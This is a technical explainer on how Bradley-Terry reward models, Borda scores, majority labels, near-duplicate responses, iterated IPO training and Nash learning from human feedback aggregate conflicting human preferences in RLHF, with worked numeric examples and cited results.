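Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. The fitted order depends entirely on which pairs they compare:

| Pairs compared | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A beats C 69% | 40% |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | B beats A 69% | 40% |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | C beats B 69% | 40% |
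| All three equally | three-way tie | none missing | |

When fitted to only two of the pairs, BTL matches the data perfectly, but its prediction for the third pair is wrong. More votes on the first two pairs would make that wrong prediction more precise. When fitted to all three pairs, BTL gives the responses equal scores, so it predicts 50% for every pair, ten points below the majority's share in each.

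Most preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, so a reward model has to predict the other comparisons by generalising from other prompts. Its ranking of two responses that nobody compared can therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collected.

### Borda scores and hidden context

BTL can put the wrong response first even without a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they were using. The paper proves that if every pair is equally likely to appear in the data, BTL orders the responses by their Borda scores, whatever the hidden context.

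This is because the fit matches each response's expected wins to its actual wins. When every response meets the same opponents equally often, a higher score means more expected wins, so the scores and the win totals have the same order. The theorem also covers fits that penalize large scores, which keeps the scores finite when one response always wins.

Suppose response A has 100 words, B has 300 and C has 500. Sixty percent of the annotators prefer shorter responses. The other 40% want about 350 words, so they prefer B, then C, then A. Every annotator always chooses the response they prefer.

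| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | BTL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% | −1.24 |

A is the first choice of 60% of people and beats both other responses, so it is the Condorcet winner. BTL still ranks B first, because everyone prefers B to C. If all three responses are equally likely before training and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained language model will produce B about 21 times as often as A.

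Ranking B first may be reasonable, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40% of people. Whether B serves people better than A depends on how strong their preferences are. Suppose the first group gets 10, 1 and 0 units of benefit from A, B and C, and the second gets 0, 2 and 1. Then A has the highest average benefit (6, compared with 1.4 for B). The majority preference in every pair matches the ranking by average benefit, but BTL ranks B above A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

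They also explain how information about the strength of preferences is lost. When people choose without error, a response's Borda score is its average percentile in people's rankings, so someone who would benefit enormously from a response adds no more to its score than someone who slightly prefers it to the rest. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 units, mentioning it benefits users by 3.2 units on average, but the reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that mention it.

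The Borda order matches the order of average benefit when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to each response's benefit. The length example violates this condition because people who dislike A tend to like B.

No other way of fitting comparisons can solve the problem in general. If people choose without error, their votes reveal only the order of their preferences, so different strengths of preference can produce identical data. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that average reward can be impossible to recover even when every annotator follows BTL. For example, A would win about 75% of pooled votes against B if every annotator had a score gap of 1.1 in favour of A, but also if half were indifferent and the other half had a gap of 10, for an average gap of 5. Their proof uses two responses and two annotators, and they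 note that comparisons among more responses can sometimes distinguish such populations.

Borda counting also rewards strategic voting. If the 60% who want the shortest response pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall to 40% and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of a hidden criterion on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then measured how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards:

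| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling the labels clearly blends the two criteria. The experiment doesn't test the Borda theorem itself, because nearly every response in HH-RLHF appears in only one comparison and many other ways of blending the criteria would also give results between those in the first two rows.

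The team's remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response and judge it by a pessimistic value from that distribution. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide distribution, so its pessimistic value is low. One version, which used the first percentile, scored the harmful response higher 13.4% of the time and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness. The improvement came from the pessimism, because using the average of the same distributions raised the harmful rate to 32.1%, which was worse than the ordinary reward model.

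The Borda theorem assumes that each response's score can be set independently, but a reward model computes all its scores with one function. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites a related objection by Dai and Fleisig that elections have a short list of candidates, while language model outputs form a vast, structured space, and the model that produces them changes as developers collect data. A restricted function can do worse than Borda. According to Ge and colleagues, when scores must be linear in a set of features, the fitted order can even contradict a unanimous preference.

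### When training respects majorities

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi et al., 2025) argues that these failures are rare in practice because developers usually collect only one label per comparison. Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses to a prompt exactly once. Each observed win rate is then 0% or 100%, and BTL ranks responses by the number of comparisons they won. A response that won all its comparisons comes first, and if the votes contain no cycle, the ranking agrees with every vote.

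With one vote per pair, however, the "majority" is a single person. In the length example, suppose a different annotator judges each pair. A wins both its comparisons with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$. B always beats C, so it wins both of its comparisons whenever it beats A, which happens 40% of the time. The other 24% of the time, the votes form a cycle. So B is more likely than A to come first, although most people prefer A to B. A reward model trained on thousands of similar prompts with one vote per pair averages over these outcomes and recovers the Borda order again.

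As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues also propose that developers who collect several votes per pair replace those votes with the majority's choice before training. With enough annotators, A then wins two comparisons, B one and C none, so the reward model ranks A first. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many others they beat.

Majority labels discard the size of each majority, since a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same label. In the length example, A wins every comparison under these labels, so the scores have no finite values. Adding a penalty on large scores makes the gaps between them finite, but the gaps then depend on the penalty as well as on people's preferences. Majority labels can therefore fix the order of the scores, but their sizes may mean little.

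### Near-copies in the training data

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with, so adding a near-copy of one response can change the order of the others. In the length example, suppose the split is 70% to 30% instead of 60% to 40%. A now has the higher Borda score, 70% compared with B's 65%. Adding a near-copy of C gives B another opponent that it always beats, which raises B's score to 77%. A's score stays at 70%, so B now ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

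A language model often writes near-copies when it answers the same prompt several times. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard BTL training is sensitive to near-copies and propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. A response's weight is the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Two near-copies roughly share the weight of one response, so A would return to first place in the example.

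In a small experiment, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that emphasised romance got the highest average reward, but after near-copies were added to the dataset, those that emphasised art did. With the weighted method, adding near-copies barely changed the rewards. No human judged these descriptions, and they caution that the experiment doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems. The weights also depend on how the developer measures the distance between two texts and on what counts as a possible response.

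If BTL is true and votes are unlimited, near-copies of a model don't affect the other models' scores. With limited votes, they can still help whoever submits them to a leaderboard. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can gain rank by entering the same model twice, even when voters follow BTL exactly. Each copy's score has its own random error, and the developer benefits from the higher score. If the two errors are independent and normal, the higher score is on average 0.56 standard errors too high. That can raise the model several places when scores are close. At the time of the study, Arena's top model had only a 58% win rate against the model in 20th place.

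Hays and colleagues propose asking each developer to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest score among them, which removes any benefit from a copy that scores high by chance. This addresses sampling error, but it wouldn't correct the change in the length example, which would remain with any number of votes.

### Whether the right order is enough

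A reward model may not need accurate choice probabilities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that it only needs to put responses in the right order. Suppose a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. Doubling or cubing every score would not change which response is kept. On this view, it hardly matters whether the noise in people's choices follows a logistic curve.

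Sun and colleagues assume that each response has a fixed true score and that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the difference between two scores is larger. Under these assumptions, they prove that if a model's ranking agrees well enough with the annotators' choices, it also mostly agrees with the true ranking. Suitable training methods then include BTL and an ordinary classifier that predicts from one response alone whether it won its comparison.

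They compared these methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of human annotators, and the results were evaluated by best-of-N sampling. The argument is most likely to work under these conditions, because labels based on a reward model's scores follow a consistent order apart from noise, and best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, not their sizes.

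In the 60% cycle, there is no right order to recover. In the length example, the majorities give the order A, B, C, which agrees with 73% of votes when people compare each pair equally often. BTL gives the order B, A, C, which agrees with only 67%. The classifier wouldn't help, because a response's probability of winning against a random opponent is its Borda score. So BTL's tendency to find the right order depends on a single true score driving the choices.

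The sizes of the scores also matter when a developer trains a language model instead of selecting among finished responses. Training changes general habits, which can help on one prompt and hurt on another. Suppose a habit raises the true score from 0 to 1 on one prompt but lowers it from 5 to 3 on another, so it does more harm than good. A reward model that outputs the square root of every true score has the right order, but under its scores the gain is 1 and the loss is only about 0.5, so training will reinforce the habit. Sizes matter even on a single prompt, because the trained model's odds of giving one response over another depend on the score gap divided by $\beta$.

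Strong preferences make the sizes especially unreliable. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) gives an example in which A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. BTL then predicts that A beats B 67% of the time. If training introduces a 1% relative error in the first rate, this prediction either falls to 50% or rises to 99.5%. (The paper gives 96% for the higher figure, but its formula gives 99.5%.) Near 0% and 100%, a tiny change in probability is a large change in log-odds, so two reward models that fit the data almost equally well can disagree widely about a pair that nobody compared.

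### What happens over repeated rounds of training

Developers often train in rounds, using responses from the latest model to collect the next set of preferences. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this process mainly for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't assume BTL. IPO raises the probability that the trained model's response beats one drawn from a sampling distribution $\mu$, minus the usual penalty. With the penalty weight written as $\beta$, its solution is

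$$\pi^*(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \mu_j\, p_{ij}\Big).$$

The sum is a Borda score that gives more weight to opponents that appear more often, so dropping the BTL assumption doesn't remove the problem. In the length example with its 60–40 split, IPO favours A only if C makes up less than 20% of the sampled responses. The same threshold applies to a BTL reward model if the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from $\mu$. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution ranks the Condorcet winner first for every set of preferences. Some distribution does so for any given set that has such a winner, but finding that distribution requires knowing something about the preferences in advance.

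If preferences are strongly transitive, IPO ranks responses correctly for any sampling distribution. Sampling then affects only the sizes of the differences between them, and under some further conditions, sampling better responses more often makes the trained model favour them more.

Repeated training can turn small preferences into near-certainties. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 60% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$. Starting from a model that produces both equally often, one round of IPO raises A's log-odds to 1, so the model produces A 73% of the time. If each later round penalizes distance from the latest model instead of the original, the log-odds rise by 1 every round and the model eventually produces A almost every time. Partly anchoring the penalty to the original model limits the log-odds, but the limit can be high. With 90% of the weight on the latest model and 10%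 on the original, they approach 10, which means the model produces A more than 99.99% of the time. BTL fits this example exactly, since there is only one pair, so the effect doesn't depend on BTL being false.

Cycles have a different effect. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on the latest model in the penalty and $\lambda$ the share of sampled responses that come from it. If each of three responses beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, the even mixture of the three is unstable when

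$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

The model then keeps shifting from one response to the next indefinitely. For the 60% cycle with $\beta = 0.1$ and all responses from the latest model, the left-hand side is 0.33 if the penalty is always measured against the original model, but 1.14 if $\alpha = 0.9$. A fairly weak cycle can therefore destabilise training that would otherwise settle.

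Chen and colleagues illustrate both effects with 4,924 strongly transitive and 118 cyclic tables of preferences, which they describe as based on real human feedback. They computed the tables from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but did not compare responses directly. The team took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they chose one of the five attributes at random and set the log-odds of preferring one response to the other equal to the difference between their ratings on that attribute.

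The cycles therefore come from changing the criterion from one pair to the next, much like the constructed cycles used to test the General Preference Model. The proportions (66% strongly transitive, 1.6% cyclic and the rest neither) depend on this procedure, so they aren't estimates of how often human preferences are cyclic. The experiments applied the training formulas to these small tables for 3,000 rounds, without training a language model. They support the mathematics but don't show that cycles have destabilised any real training run.

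### Nash learning from human feedback

The main alternative to scores is to treat preference as a game. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) starts with a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts the probability that people prefer the first. Two language models each offer a response, and each tries to offer the one people prefer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its behaviour. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that a response from model $\pi$ beats one from model $\pi'$. The solution is

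$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Such a $\pi^*$ always exists, and no other model beats it more than half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner and stresses that it doesn't require transitive preferences. It is the same idea as the maximal lottery that Khalaf and colleagues applied to Arena votes, but over responses instead of language models.

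In the length example, the solution is to produce A every time, because A beats both of the others. Adding near-copies of B or C doesn't change this. When preferences form a cycle, the solution is a mixture. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%. The equilibrium mixture produces A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time, and it wins exactly 50% of the time against each response. If each pair is compared equally often, BTL would give B and C the same score, since each wins 55% of its comparisons on average.

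In practice, both players also pay a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this makes the equilibrium unique. It satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta\big).$$

If repeated IPO converged, it would also reach this equilibrium, provided that all sampled responses came from the latest model and the penalty was always measured against the original. But on the 60% cycle with $\beta = 0.05$, it would never converge. The Nash learning paper therefore proposes Nash-MD, an algorithm that trains the model against a mixture of its current and original versions. The paper proves that Nash-MD reaches the equilibrium when it can adjust the probability of each response separately. A neural network can't do that, so the proof doesn't cover the versions used to train language models.

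The equilibrium still doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so it would leave out the Pell Grant, which 80% of users prefer not to read about. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much average benefit such methods can lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit possible, given a limit on drift from the starting model, to the average benefit the method achieves. Suppose each person's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1, and their log-odds of choosing one response over another are $c$ times the difference in benefit. Nash learning then has a distortion of about $c/2$ when $c$ is large, and no method can guarantee a better ratio. The paper's results for standard reward-based training are worse.

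The loss can be large, as an example with $c = 10$ shows. Suppose 31% of people get a benefit of 1 from response A and none from B, while the other 69% get 0.1 from B and none from A. The first group almost always chooses A, but the second chooses B only 73% of the time because its benefit from B is small. B still wins 50.4% of the pooled votes, so Nash learning without a penalty always produces B, for an average benefit of 0.069. Always producing A would give 0.31, about 4.5 times as much. A BTL reward model would also favour B here. Nash learning can have an advantage only with more than two responses or a penalty for drifting, and that advantage is in the worst case, which may not be typical.

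These guarantees also assume that the preference model predicts human preferences accurately. If it is trained on one pair of responses per prompt, the data contain no direct evidence of cycles, so any cycle it predicts is extrapolated from other prompts. A network that takes two responses in order can also give inconsistent predictions when the order is swapped, unless its design prevents this.

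The Nash learning paper tested its algorithms on summaries of Reddit posts and concluded that the approach is promising. No published study appears to have shown that human judges prefer the outputs of Nash learning to those of a comparable model trained on a BTL reward. A fair test would tune the penalty separately for each method, because with the same $\beta$ they move very different distances from the starting model, and that alone could cause a difference in human ratings. For example, if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, BTL reward training makes A 58 times as likely as B, while the regularised Nash equilibrium makes it only 2.7 times as likely. The test would also include prompts on which people's preferences are known to violate BTL, since Nash learning may have little to improve on other prompts.
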